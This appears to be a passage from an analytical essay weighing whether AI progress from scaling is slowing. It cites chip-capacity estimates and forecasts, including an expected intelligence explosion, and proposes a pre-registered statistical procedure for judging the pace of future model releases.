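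The first takeaway is not a claim that a tenfold increase in compute now achieves less. The German announcement, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), similarly attributes the limits to the availability of data and computing resources. Constantin says new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel therefore expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Sara Hooker is one of the panel's 12 members, and this expectation resembles her 2025 argument, so it deserves less weight from anyone who has already counted that argument.

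The first takeaway describes 2024 and 2025 accurately but is less convincing as a forecast, because OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, after the shift to reasoning. Whether data is scarce is still disputed. The researcher interviewed in *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs* describes the optimists' view that developers can turn compute into data by generating text and building environments for reinforcement learning. The researcher doubts this and considers high-quality human data more valuable, but the interview includes no measurement that would settle the question.

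The figures on computing capacity are better, and they show a constraint that is tightening slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips could serve 4.6 times as much work by AI agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold in the same quarter of 2025.

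On a logarithmic scale, 3.3-fold growth is about a fifth less than 4.6-fold growth. The next generation of Nvidia chips should also bring a smaller improvement than the last, about 2.2-fold per chip instead of eightfold. These figures are calculated capacities, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the newest chips achieved about half of what Epoch's formula predicted. A drop of this size would support Ord's date but would not confirm his reason for it.

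The third prediction is that progress will speed up dramatically. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before fits this forecast better than it fits Ord's, although it also fits a temporary burst. Data from 2027 should quickly distinguish the two forecasts, because this one implies a pace well above 15 ECI points a year and Ord's implies a pace below that.

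### A procedure for the next disputed release

People will argue about the next disappointing model as they did about GPT-5. The argument would be more productive if someone took the following steps before the scores are published.

1. Name the claim. "Scaling is over" could mean any of five things, from a broken scaling law to falling value for users. Suppose that the claim is about pace, and that the ECI record has slowed from 15 points a year to 7.5.
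2. Choose measures with room above the best score. A test on which the best model gets 30% of the sound questions right can register several more generations of progress. There must also be enough questions. The math olympiad's six problems a year are far too few to reveal a change of pace.
3. Fix the harness and the inference budget. Run the old and new models with the same tools at two spending limits, for example $1 and $10 per task.
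4. Publish the thresholds and the waiting period. Otherwise, people on both sides can choose whichever date and score suits them.
5. If the claim is about returns to compute, find a comparison that holds post-training fixed.

For the claim about pace, the thresholds can come from the likelihood ratio. The standard error of the measured change in pace is about 4.3 points a year after six months of new records and 2.6 after twelve, if both include the uncertainty in the old trend. With bell-shaped errors, the ratios for a halved pace against an unchanged one are:

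| Measured pace | Ratio after 6 months | Ratio after 12 months | Probability of a halving after 12 months, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points a year | 4.7 | 67 | 96% |
| 10 points a year | 1.7 | 4.1 | 58% |
| 12 points a year | 0.7 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 15 points a year | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.5% |

After six months, the ratio would be below 5 even if the measured pace were exactly half the old one, so it would be too early to announce a result. After a year, a reasonable rule is to accept that the pace has halved if the ratio is above 10, which means a measured pace below 9.2 points a year, and to reject it if the ratio is below one tenth, which means a pace above 13.3.

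Any result in between leaves the question open, and the organizers should announce in advance that they will report it as undecided. If the pace hasn't changed, this rule gives the right answer about 74% of the time, no answer about 24% of the time and the wrong answer about 1% of the time. The table compares only two possibilities, though. A milder slowdown, to 11 or 12 points a year, would usually produce a result in the undecided range.

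A test of returns to compute should start from base models instead of finished products. With open-weight models, outsiders can give two base models from the same family the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then compare them at the same inference budget. The two should also share their pretraining data and methods. For closed models, only the developer can do this.

One such pair gives the return over one range of compute. To tell whether the return is falling, the tester needs at least three models, each with about ten times the training compute of the last, and a forecast for the largest, written before it finished training. If the second model beats the first by 10 points and the third is forecast to gain another 10, an actual gain of 7 would suggest falling returns, as long as the margin of error on that gain is well under 3 points.
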